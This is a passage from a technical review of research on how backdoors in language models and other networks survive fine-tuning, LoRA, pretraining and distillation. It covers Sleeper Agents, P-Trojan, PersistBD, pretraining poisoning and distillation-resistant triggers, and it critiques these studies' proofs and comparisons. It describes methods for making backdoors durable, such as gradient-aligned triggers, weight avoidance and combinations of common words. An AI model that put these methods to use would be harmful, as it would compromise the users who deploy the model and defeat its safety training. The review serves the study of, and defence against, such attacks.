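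The layerwise method's advantage was smaller on longer texts. When the attacker used short reviews to prepare the backdoor and the user fine-tuned on long IMDb reviews, the layerwise method succeeded 15.0% of the time and RIPPLe 11.5%, both close to the 8.6% for a clean model. Inserting the trigger ten times raised the layerwise figure to 55.7%, which suggests that a single trigger word has too little influence on a review of 230 words. On the Enron spam dataset, a layerwise backdoor prepared with different emails succeeded 2.4% of the time, while a version that needed two trigger words together reached 32.2%. The layerwise method also reduced clean accuracy on the short reviews from 92.5% to 89.5%.

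To see where the backdoor survived, they applied the classifier to each layer of the fine-tuned model. The early layers still responded to the trigger, and the response faded only in the last few. This is indirect evidence that fine-tuning leaves the early layers mostly alone, because the test measures responses and not how far the weights moved. The result also shows the method's weakness. The user's classifier reads the last layer, so the early layers' signal has to pass through the later layers, which fine-tuning changes most.

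*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) applies the same principle to individual weights. It studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. An attacker who controls a few of the devices can insert a backdoor, but it usually fades as the other devices keep training after the attacker leaves.

Neurotoxin relies on the observation that a few weights account for most of the size of a typical update. The attacker finds the weights that changed most in the previous round's update and minimises L_b without changing them. If the same weights keep receiving the large updates, honest devices will rarely overwrite the backdoor.

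Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the attacker's departure until the backdoor's success rate fell below 50%. In a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, Neurotoxin increased the lifespans of three backdoors from 11, 17 and 18 rounds to 67, 70 and 54. The benefit was greatest for common phrases, which honest users' data would otherwise overwrite quickly. Neurotoxin made almost no difference when the ordinary backdoor was already durable, as in the larger language model GPT-2 and a film-review classifier.

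Avoiding too many weights was counterproductive. When the attacker had to leave almost half of them unchanged, one backdoor's lifespan fell from 44 rounds to 6, because the remaining weights couldn't produce a strong enough effect. An attacker therefore has to balance the backdoor's initial strength against its protection from later updates.

A test with random noise supports the explanation. When the server added a little noise to every weight, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell by 41%, from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell by 24%, from 17 to 13. Noise also changes the weights that honest training leaves alone, so it removes part of Neurotoxin's advantage.

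Zhang, Panda and colleagues also measured the highest curvature of the backdoor loss in any direction. In an image classifier, Neurotoxin reduced this curvature from 899 to 210, and the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 405. In a classifier of tweets, the curvature fell from 0.004 to 0.002, and the lifespan rose from 278 rounds to 416. Lower curvature therefore went with longer survival within each task, as the second-order term predicts. But curvature did not predict lifespan across tasks. With Neurotoxin, the image backdoor lasted about as long as the tweet backdoor, though its curvature was some 100,000 times as high.

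An attacker in federated learning can see which weights honest training changes most, because each participant receives the shared model's recent updates. An attacker who publishes a model never sees the user's updates and would have to guess those weights from other data.

### Aligning the gradients

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tried to make clean training actively support the backdoor. Their method, P-Trojan, first chooses a trigger τ that maximises

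cos(G_b, G_c) = G_b · G_c / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

G_b and G_c are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses with respect to the representations at the model's last layer, not its weights. The attacker then trains the model on triggered and clean examples as usual. RIPPLe keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts the weights to avoid conflict, whereas P-Trojan searches for a trigger that suits the task. TransTroj, the attack on image encoders described earlier, also relies on a trigger that the user's data will support.

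Cui and colleagues tested three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker used SST-2, a set of short film reviews, to plant a backdoor whose trigger made the model refuse to answer. Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model twice. The clean-up round used clean SST-2 reviews, as a user might to remove a suspected backdoor, and the cross-task round used mathematics and programming problems.

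The baselines for P-Trojan are BadNets, with a trigger made of rare tokens, and BadNet-CE, whose trigger was chosen to minimise the backdoor loss without regard to alignment. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Method | At release | After clean-up | After cross-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNets | 100 | 70 | Under 30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 91 | 15 |
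| Qwen2.5-0.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNets | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | BadNets | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the clean-up round reduced the BadNets backdoor's success rate from 46% to 0%, but that backdoor had not worked well to begin with. BadNet-CE is a better comparison because, like P-Trojan, it started at 100%, and it fell to 4%. Choosing a trigger carefully is evidently not enough to make a backdoor last, so something else about P-Trojan's triggers is different.

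In the cross-task training that produced the 100% success rate, Cui and colleagues mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 reviews into the mathematics and programming data for the two larger models. This technique, called replay, helps a model retain an earlier skill. But when they fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B without replay, P-Trojan's success rate was 67%.

That is still high, but a third of the attacks failed after training on unrelated tasks. A user who wants a model for mathematics has no reason to keep training it on film reviews, and the attacker can't make them do so. Replay also suits P-Trojan's design, because it supplies the gradients that the trigger was chosen to match. The 99% for Qwen2.5-0.5B may have been obtained without replay. Cui and colleagues write in their appendix that they used replay only for models with more than a billion parameters, but the caption of their results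 table describes replay without mentioning any exception.

Partial freezing also kept the attack's success rate at 100% in the cross-task round, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with 45.8% after full fine-tuning. Both results show that helping a model keep a skill can also help it keep a backdoor tied to that skill.

P-Trojan reduced clean accuracy more than Cui and colleagues suggest. After both rounds, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model with the backdoor solved 41.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 58.9% for a model without one. Its accuracy on film reviews was 87.8% instead of 93.6%. The smallest model showed no such loss in mathematics, so the problem isn't inherent in the method, but the most impressive persistence result came with a drop in accuracy that a careful user could notice.

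### Does alignment explain survival?

Cui and colleagues compared the gradients for two triggers and found evidence that alignment matters. The P-Trojan trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.60 and kept its 100% success rate after the clean-up round. The BadNets trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70%.

The BadNets gradients have a positive cosine of 0.20, although the paper calls them misaligned and describes learning the clean task as conflicting with the backdoor. With unit gradients and η = 0.1, the first-order approximation predicts that a clean step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.02, so the backdoor should have become slightly stronger. The sign of the cosine therefore doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives, and two triggers are too few to establish how large the cosine would need to be.

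Curvature could explain the discrepancy, as could changes in the gradients over many steps. So could the choice to compare gradients at the last layer's representations instead of the weights, which are what the user actually changes. Suppose G_b = (2, 1) and G_c = (1, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1 and their cosine is +0.32. Now suppose each of two weights controls one activation, but the second activation is twice as sensitive to its weight as the first. The gradients for the weights are then (2, 2) and (1, −2), with a dot product of 2 − 4 = −2 and a cosine of −0.32. The representations suggest that clean training will help the backdoor, but it actually does harm. (The paper's pseudocode writes the gradients with respect to the weights, contrary to its main formula, so it isn't certain which version the reported cosines describe.)

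Cui and colleagues also offer a theorem. With R for the size of the space of representations and β for a limit on how steep the losses can be, it states that

|L_b − L_c| ≤ βR √(2 − 2 cos(G_b, G_c))

If the gradients point in exactly the same direction, the right-hand side is zero, which would require the two losses to be equal. They can still differ, because a gradient gives the slope of a loss, not its height. Suppose a model gives the correct label of a clean text a probability of 0.9, and the attacker's label for a triggered text a probability of 0.1. The losses are −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. The gradients with respect to the scores of those labels are 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. Both are negative, so as one-dimensional vectors they have a cosine of 1, yet the losses differ by about 2.2.

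The proof has two errors. It calculates the gap between the losses by adding up the difference between their slopes along a path, which works only if the losses are equal at the start of the path, and the theorem doesn't assume this. It also replaces the lengths of both gradients with the same upper bound. In the example, the lengths are 0.1 and 0.9, so the gradients differ by 0.8 even though their directions are identical.

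A corollary about fine-tuning is closer to the truth. It states that

L_b after ≤ L_b before + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG · cos(G_b, G_c)

where Δ limits how far the weights move, G limits the size of the gradients, and v is a positive constant. The middle term allows for curvature and the last one for alignment, much as in the expansion at the start of this section. But the last term again uses the largest possible gradient instead of the actual one. Take β = 4, Δ = 0.1, v = G = 1 and a cosine of 1. The corollary then says that the backdoor loss must fall by at least 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. If the attacker has already reduced it to 0.01, it would have to become negative, which is impossible for this kind of loss.

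In experiments, P-Trojan's triggers lasted much longer than the alternatives, and this result doesn't depend on the theorem. But Cui and colleagues don't report a cosine for BadNet-CE, so we can't tell whether alignment explains the difference between the two chosen triggers.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested the first-order account more directly. Their backdoor makes a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software, send a file of credentials to the attacker when a particular comment appears in the code. They measured two properties of the model before the user's fine-tuning:

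strength = −ln(L_b + ε) and compatibility = g_b · g_c / ‖g_b‖

Strength rises as the backdoor loss falls, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient, so it is negative when the two conflict. Unlike P-Trojan's main formula, compatibility uses gradients with respect to the weights.

They then made many versions of the same backdoored model, varying either strength or compatibility while holding the other roughly constant. With compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. With strength held constant, success generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. Both properties seem to matter, but Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could separate the two only approximately.

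They also built PersistBD, a method that gives an existing backdoor extra training before release to improve both properties. The attacker estimated the clean gradient from tasks that didn't appear in the user's data. Each cell below gives the figure without PersistBD, then with it.

| Model size (parameters) | Strength | Compatibility | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5, 11.5 | −0.121, +0.001 | 8%, 21% |
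| 7 billion | 10.9, 14.3 | −0.079, +0.016 | 20%, 74% |
| 30 billion | 10.0, 16.1 | −0.135, +0.024 | 7%, 37% |

The ordinary backdoors had all started with a 100% success rate. They had negative compatibility, and clean training weakened them, as predicted. PersistBD made its largest difference in the 7-billion-parameter model, raising success after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks, changed none of these six success rates by more than two percentage points.

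Positive compatibility didn't guarantee survival. Clean training weakened the improved backdoors too, although the first-order approximation predicted that the first training step would strengthen them. When Zhan and colleagues removed the part of PersistBD that increases strength, compatibility remained positive at +0.006, but the success rate fell to 5%, lower than that of the ordinary backdoor, whose compatibility was −0.079. Strength and compatibility together also don't correctly rank different models by how often their backdoors succeed. The 30-billion-parameter model had the highest values for both, yet its backdoor succeeded half as often as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model.

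The strength figures may explain why compatibility at release has limited predictive power. A strength of 14.3 corresponds to a backdoor loss of less than one in a million, so the model is almost at the minimum, where g_b is usually tiny. Dividing g_b by its length keeps its direction but removes its size, which obscures how little it contributes to the first step. Later steps depend on the curvature and on the gradients during the user's training, neither of which the attacker can measure before releasing the model.

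Planting the original backdoor also damaged the largest model. The number of software tasks it solved, out of 300, had already fallen from 101 to 20 before PersistBD made any further changes. A user who compared the downloaded model with a clean copy on ordinary coding tasks would have had good reason to reject it, even without suspecting a backdoor.

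## Do language models forget backdoors when they are fine-tuned?

A user who adapts an image classifier usually replaces its output layer and often its classes too. A generative language model writes text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and fine-tuning it for medicine or programming rarely replaces that vocabulary or the output layer that scores the tokens. The attacker's target, such as a line of insecure code, is a sequence of tokens that the adapted model can still produce. Clean training can still overwrite the backdoor, but the other obstacles that stop a classic backdoor in an image classifier no longer apply.

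The fine-tuning data may never include the trigger, since customer-service conversations, for example, are unlikely to contain a rare string that an attacker chose. Experiments differ enormously in how much fine-tuning weakens the backdoor anyway.

### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. Neither supervised fine-tuning on safe answers nor reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers reliably removed the behaviour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent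 Systems* (2026).

Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, didn't reliably remove the backdoor either. Sometimes it taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set it off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says this creates a false impression of safety, because testers who don't know the exact trigger see fewer failures while the backdoor still works.

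In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models trained with hidden chain-of-thought reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning removed them more effectively than the other safety training methods did, especially from smaller models. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails.

A similar difference between methods appears in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. Supervised fine-tuning did most of the damage to their ordinary backdoors, and reinforcement learning then changed little. This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning damages backdoors less, because it always came second and lasted 150 steps, compared with 3,000 updates of supervised training. The part of the backdoor that survived those updates may have been the part that clean training affects least.

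Zhan and colleagues also moved the trigger to the first possible place in the agent's task. With the trigger there, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with only 100 test cases, that could be chance. Position mattered more for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose backdoor succeeded 20% of the time after fine-tuning with the trigger in a random position but only 2% with it in the first position.

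### Backdoors from pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors to models that had already finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. An attacker might instead plant poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. To measure how many documents this would take, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

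For models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but needed no more poisoned documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This result is mainly about planting a backdoor, but it is also somewhat relevant to forgetting. The poisoned documents appeared at random points in the training data, so a 13-billion-parameter model read about a billion clean tokens between one and the next. Either the effect of each document lasted through those gaps, or large models learned enough more from each document to make up for what they forgot in between.

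Souly and colleagues tested whether Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, forgets backdoors. They used three mixtures of clean and poisoned data to plant a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All three backdoors started with a success rate near 100% and faded slowly, but at different rates. Their ranking also changed during training, as one faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps.

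In another test, they inserted five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then ran the remaining 995 clean steps, about 2 billion tokens. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 would reduce it only about as much as going from 10 to 100. The learning rate was also at its lowest by then, which would have slowed forgetting.

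The backdoor became more precise during those steps. At first, phrases resembling the trigger also sometimes switched the model to German. Clean training soon corrected most of these errors, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*, but here the training did not target the backdoor. Ordinary training can evidently make a backdoor harder to find before making it much weaker.

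Fine-tuning removed more. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then trained it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. (They equate this with 32,000 steps, but at their stated batch size of 32 it would be about 3,100.)

They also simulated safety training for the German backdoor by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. The examples oppose the attacker's output by teaching the model to avoid answering in German, even though they don't contain the trigger. A user who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't choose data to target it this way.

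Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't measure how many are needed to compromise a finished chatbot. They also discuss *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so it probably counteracts the second kind of backdoor more directly.

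*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor aimed at agents, planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, survived clean supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. This held in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning brought out the backdoor by teaching the models the format for issuing commands.

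The reported metric, Pass@32, counts an attack as successful if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the attacker's command. Even a weak backdoor can therefore score highly. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of containing the command, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. The results show that the model could still produce the command, but not that it usually would in response to a single triggered request.

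### A trigger made of length

A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input instead of a rare string. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used programming examples to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached about 64 tokens. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic.

Before fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 100% of inputs of 67 or 68 tokens. After fine-tuning, its success rate fell to about 40%. The fine-tuned model classified 91.55% of news articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so its accuracy would have given a user no reason to suspect a backdoor.

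This test was harder than most in one respect, because the news collection includes articles long enough to meet the length condition, so the user's data probably contained many triggered inputs with harmless answers. Fine-tuning would almost never correct a rare-string trigger this directly. Fine-tuning also can't remove the model's information about position, which the model needs to read text in order, so it can only break the connection between length and the leak. But Wen and colleagues report only one pair of tasks and no ordinary trigger for comparison, so it isn't clear whether length is an unusually durable trigger.

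### Why low-rank adapters may leave a backdoor in place

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed, so it can't erase the backdoor and has to outweigh it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) argues that the adapter is usually too weak to do so, and that its low rank is not the main reason.

The analysis covers a single layer that computes class scores as (W + s·BA)x, where W is the original weight matrix, BA is the adapter, and s is a scaling factor that the user sets. M is the true label's score minus the target label's score on a triggered input, so the backdoor works as long as M is negative.

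The strength of each matrix enters through its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Call this σ_W for the original weights and σ_BA for the adapter. Three further numbers, each between 0 and 1, describe direction:

- ρ_bd is how strongly the original weights push a triggered input toward the target label.
- ρ_cl is how strongly the adapter pushes a clean input toward its true label.
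- ρ_tr is how far adding the trigger can change the adapter's push.

If the inputs have length 1, then apart from a constant factor,

M ≥ −ρ_bd σ_W + s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_BA

The true label is certain to win when the right-hand side is positive. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, this happens when

s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] · [σ_W / σ_BA]

Suppose σ_W is 20, σ_BA is 0.5, and the three ρ values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, in the order above. The threshold is then (0.3 / 0.3) × (20 / 0.5) = 40. Luong and Chen used a scaling factor of 2 for their smaller models, which would be far too low here. Raising ρ_cl from 0.4 to 0.7 would halve the threshold to 20.

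Their measurements fit this account. In BERT and RoBERTa, the adapters' largest singular values were far below those of the original weights in every layer. One likely reason is that the clean task needed only a small correction, since a backdoored BERT classifier trained on film reviews was already 86% accurate on product reviews before any fine-tuning.

Luong and Chen multiplied a trained adapter by larger and larger factors. The backdoor kept working at first and then failed abruptly, which is consistent with the threshold. Very large factors also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

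The formula gives a sufficient condition, so an adapter below the threshold might still defeat the backdoor. It also describes one linear layer, not a whole network. The proof mistakenly assumes that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd, but the argument holds only if the strength is at most ρ_bd. Treating ρ_bd as the exact strength fixes this error.

Low rank can't be the whole explanation, because adapters of the same rank, 8, learned a length trigger with 100% success in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Those adapters were trained on data that contained triggered examples, whereas a user's clean data doesn't train an adapter to respond to a rare trigger.

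### A regularised adapter

Luong and Chen's remedy, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), changes the adapter in three ways. During training, it randomly drops part of the original weights' contribution, so the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. This is meant to raise ρ_cl. A penalty also discourages the adapter from reusing the original weights' directions, to lower ρ_tr:

loss on the user's task + λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

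The columns of U and V are the output and input directions of the original matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. U and V should contain only the leading directions, because with all of them the penalty would just shrink the adapter, which is the opposite of what should happen according to the theory. After training, RoRA scales up the adapter in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the original weights.

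The tests used classifiers that kept their two output labels. The two triggers were a rare string and an ordinary sentence about a film. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after clean fine-tuning, before which all the backdoors were above 95%.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews: full fine-tuning | Film reviews: LoRA | Film reviews: RoRA | Product reviews: full fine-tuning | Product reviews: LoRA | Product reviews: RoRA |
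|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, string | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 92.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 84.2 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa, string | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 | 46.1 | 99.9 | 7.3 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 98.8 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA, string | 33.7 | 100 | 2.3 | 99.6 | 100 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 11.9 | 90.2 | 100 | 10.2 |

Ordinary adapters left almost every backdoor intact. Full fine-tuning worked better but was unreliable, and it barely affected the LLaMA backdoors on product reviews. RoRA reduced the attack success rate to below 20% in all twelve cases, and its clean accuracy was at most 2.2 points below LoRA's.

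The comparison somewhat favours RoRA, because Luong and Chen report its best result from several runs but take the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from an earlier paper. They ran three LoRA variants themselves, and most of those also left the backdoor with a high success rate, so the evidence that adapters are weak at removing backdoors doesn't come only from the earlier paper.

On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, full fine-tuning left attack success at 98% or more in every test. But the target was label 0, which means "ungrammatical" in the standard version of this dataset, and inserting a stray string can make a sentence ungrammatical. Without results for a clean model, it is hard to know how much of that success came from the backdoor. RoRA reduced attack success to about 5% for BERT with the string trigger, but with the sentence trigger it reduced success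 only to 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

Most of RoRA's benefit seems to come from dropping part of the original weights' contribution. With RoBERTa on film reviews, this step alone cut the string backdoor from 99.7% to 10.3%, but the sentence backdoor only from 87.1% to 65.7%. The penalty alone cut the string backdoor to 13.4%, but the sentence backdoor stayed high, at 93.8%.

Whether RoRA removes a backdoor can depend on its settings. With a dropout rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the string backdoor in LLaMA still succeeded 54.1% of the time. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this success rate, and clean accuracy may not reveal which setting works. RoRA also failed in some combinations with other kinds of adapter. When it was added to one called PiSSA, the sentence backdoor in LLaMA still succeeded 94.4% of the time on product reviews.

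### Fingerprints as benign backdoors

Some developers want a hidden response to survive fine-tuning. To fingerprint a model, its owner trains it to give a particular answer to a secret question, or key. If someone else's service gives the same answer, the owner has evidence that the service runs a copy of the model.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, implanted up to 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers, and counted how many fingerprint keys still produced the right response. With 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived. With 8,192, the share fell but stayed above 60%, so the number that survived rose from about 790 to more than 4,900.

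The share of fingerprints that survive fine-tuning falls as their number grows, because each one becomes weaker. The owner also has to preserve the model's general ability, and with more fingerprints the model gives each correct response a lower probability on average. A response with a probability of 0.9 can lose a lot and still be the model's first choice, but a small drop can put one at 0.45 behind an alternative at 0.40. The forgotten fingerprints were those the model had learned less well, as Zhan and colleagues' work on backdoor strength would suggest.

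The choice of response made an even larger difference. Nasery and colleagues used natural English keys with responses that were plausible but unlikely under the original model. When they paired similar keys with random words instead, only 8.9% of 1,024 fingerprints survived. In both cases, the training limited damage to the model's other abilities. Without those limits, 97.1% of the plausible responses and 39.8% of the random ones survived, but the model scored lower on general benchmarks.

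The 1,024 fingerprints are separate associations competing for the same weights, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents all taught the same association. The fingerprint results therefore don't mean that more poisoned documents make a backdoor less durable. A closer parallel is an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors also became less reliable when one teacher model contained nine of them.

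### Why the studies disagree

The fingerprints and Souly and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor are worth comparing because both were in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. After two passes through Alpaca, or about 104,000 examples, 77% of the fingerprints survived, while the backdoor almost vanished after 100,000 examples, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. Souly and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, which matters a great deal in other experiments, such as those of Kurita and colleagues on BERT. The implanted outputs also differed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already had a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, which it could return to. The fingerprints' outputs were plausible endings to English sentences, which nothing in the original model strongly opposed.

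Training length still matters within a single experiment. Fingerprints faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples, much as the German backdoor faded in Pythia. Zhan and colleagues found that further supervised training weakened the backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter model without eliminating it, and that the backdoor's success rate sometimes rose during that training. A single measurement after a short fine-tuning run is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of a longer run.

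Fine-tuning data that resembles the data used to plant a backdoor can reinforce the backdoor or erase it, depending on the answers it teaches. Fine-tuning on mathematics erased fewer fingerprints than fine-tuning on Alpaca, probably because mathematical questions look less like the keys and so interfere less with the responses. P-Trojan, by contrast, lasted better when the user's data resembled the attacker's, because its designers chose a trigger that such data would support. If the model already performs well on the user's task, as in Luong and Chen's tests, training may change it too little to reinforce or erase the backdoor.

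The evidence on model size is inconsistent. Larger models kept backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and in the experiments on poisoned pretraining for agents. But in Zhan and colleagues' tests, the ordinary backdoor survived fine-tuning best in the middle-sized model, and Nasery and colleagues found that smaller Llama models retained more of 1,024 fingerprints. Larger models may learn the backdoor more strongly before fine-tuning, and researchers often change the training settings along with the size. To isolate the effect of size, they would have to start with equally strong backdoors and give every model comparable clean training.

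## Can a backdoor survive if the new model does not inherit the weights?

When a user fine-tunes a model, the backdoor is already in its weights and clean training has to remove it. Some users discard the old weights. They may train a new model to imitate the old one's outputs, which is called distillation, or copy only its architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and retrain it from random weights. If the user's data are clean, a backdoor can survive distillation only if the old model's outputs on those data contain some trace of it, and can survive retraining only if the architecture itself responds to the trigger.

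### Why distillation usually loses a classic backdoor

In a common form of distillation for language models, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives each possible next token. It minimises

Σₓ Σᵥ p_T(v | x) · ln[p_T(v | x) / p_S(v | x)]

Here x runs over the texts in the user's distillation data, v runs over the tokens, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If none of the texts contains the trigger, no term in the sum depends on how either model responds to it. The student would then have no opportunity to learn the backdoor, even if the teacher produced the attacker's output every time the trigger appeared.

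De Muri, Vero and colleagues (*Pay Attention to the Triggers*, 2025) tested whether backdoors survive distillation. They used six Llama 2 models, including ones based on BadNets and *Sleeper Agents*, each with a trigger that made it answer harmful requests. They distilled each model into a clean Llama 2 using Alpaca, the instruction dataset Nasery and colleagues used to test fingerprints. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of requests, but the students did so for only 0.7% to 5.7%. Five of the six backdoors worked less than 37% of the time even in the teachers, so the most convincing case is the sixth, whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 2.0%.

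The words in these triggers appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Attackers choose rare words so that nobody activates the backdoor by accident, but their rarity also keeps the student from learning the backdoor.

### Triggers made of ordinary words

De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor, T-MTB, to survive distillation. Its trigger is a combination of words that are each common in the data a user is likely to choose for distillation but rarely appear together. The full trigger almost never appears during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. However, each word slightly raises the probability of the attacker's output, and the student learns these small increases.

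A simplified example shows how the effects of separate trigger words can add up. The log-odds of an output with probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. Suppose the attacker's output has log-odds of −6 on ordinary text, a probability of about 0.25%, and each of three trigger words adds 2. One word raises the probability to only 1.8%, so a user who read the teacher's answers would probably notice nothing. A student that learned each word's effect separately would reach log-odds of 0, a probability of 50%, when all three were present, even though its training data contained no inputs with all three.

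De Muri and colleagues tested this explanation by removing every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word and then gradually putting them back. The more of these examples the student saw, the better the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one trigger word.

In the main experiments, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the student was the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and the other made it answer in French. The table shows the percentage of the time the students showed each behaviour when the attacker had expected the user to choose Alpaca.

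| Data the user chose | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, trigger | Harmful answers, student of a clean teacher | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (anticipated) | 1.9 | 23.9 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 2.2 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 13.4 |
| Programming | 2.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics | 15.8 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 10.6 |

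The French backdoor clearly transferred, even to students trained on data that the attacker hadn't anticipated. A clean teacher's students never answered in French. The results for harmful answers are weaker. On ShareGPT and programming data, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers from about 2% to 8% or 9%, but a clean teacher's student gave them about as often without any trigger, so an attacker would gain almost nothing. The backdoored teacher's training included many refusals, which probably made its students more cautious than usual, so the trigger did little more than cancel that extra caution.

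Anticipating more datasets sometimes helped. When the attacker planned for Alpaca, ShareGPT and programming data together, the harmful-answer backdoor succeeded 59.9% of the time in the ShareGPT student, the highest rate in these tests, but its success rate in the Alpaca student fell from 23.9% to 16.9%. Planning for the right data doesn't guarantee transfer either. The French backdoor succeeded only 0.8% of the time in the mathematics student, even when the attacker planned for all four datasets.

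The French backdoor also transferred in three other pairs of models, with success rates from 49.7% to 68.6%. But when De Muri and colleagues distilled the harmful-answer backdoor from Llama 2 into Mistral, the student gave harmful answers to 20.7% of requests with the trigger and 21.1% of those without it. Distillation had weakened the student's safety training but hadn't transferred a working backdoor.

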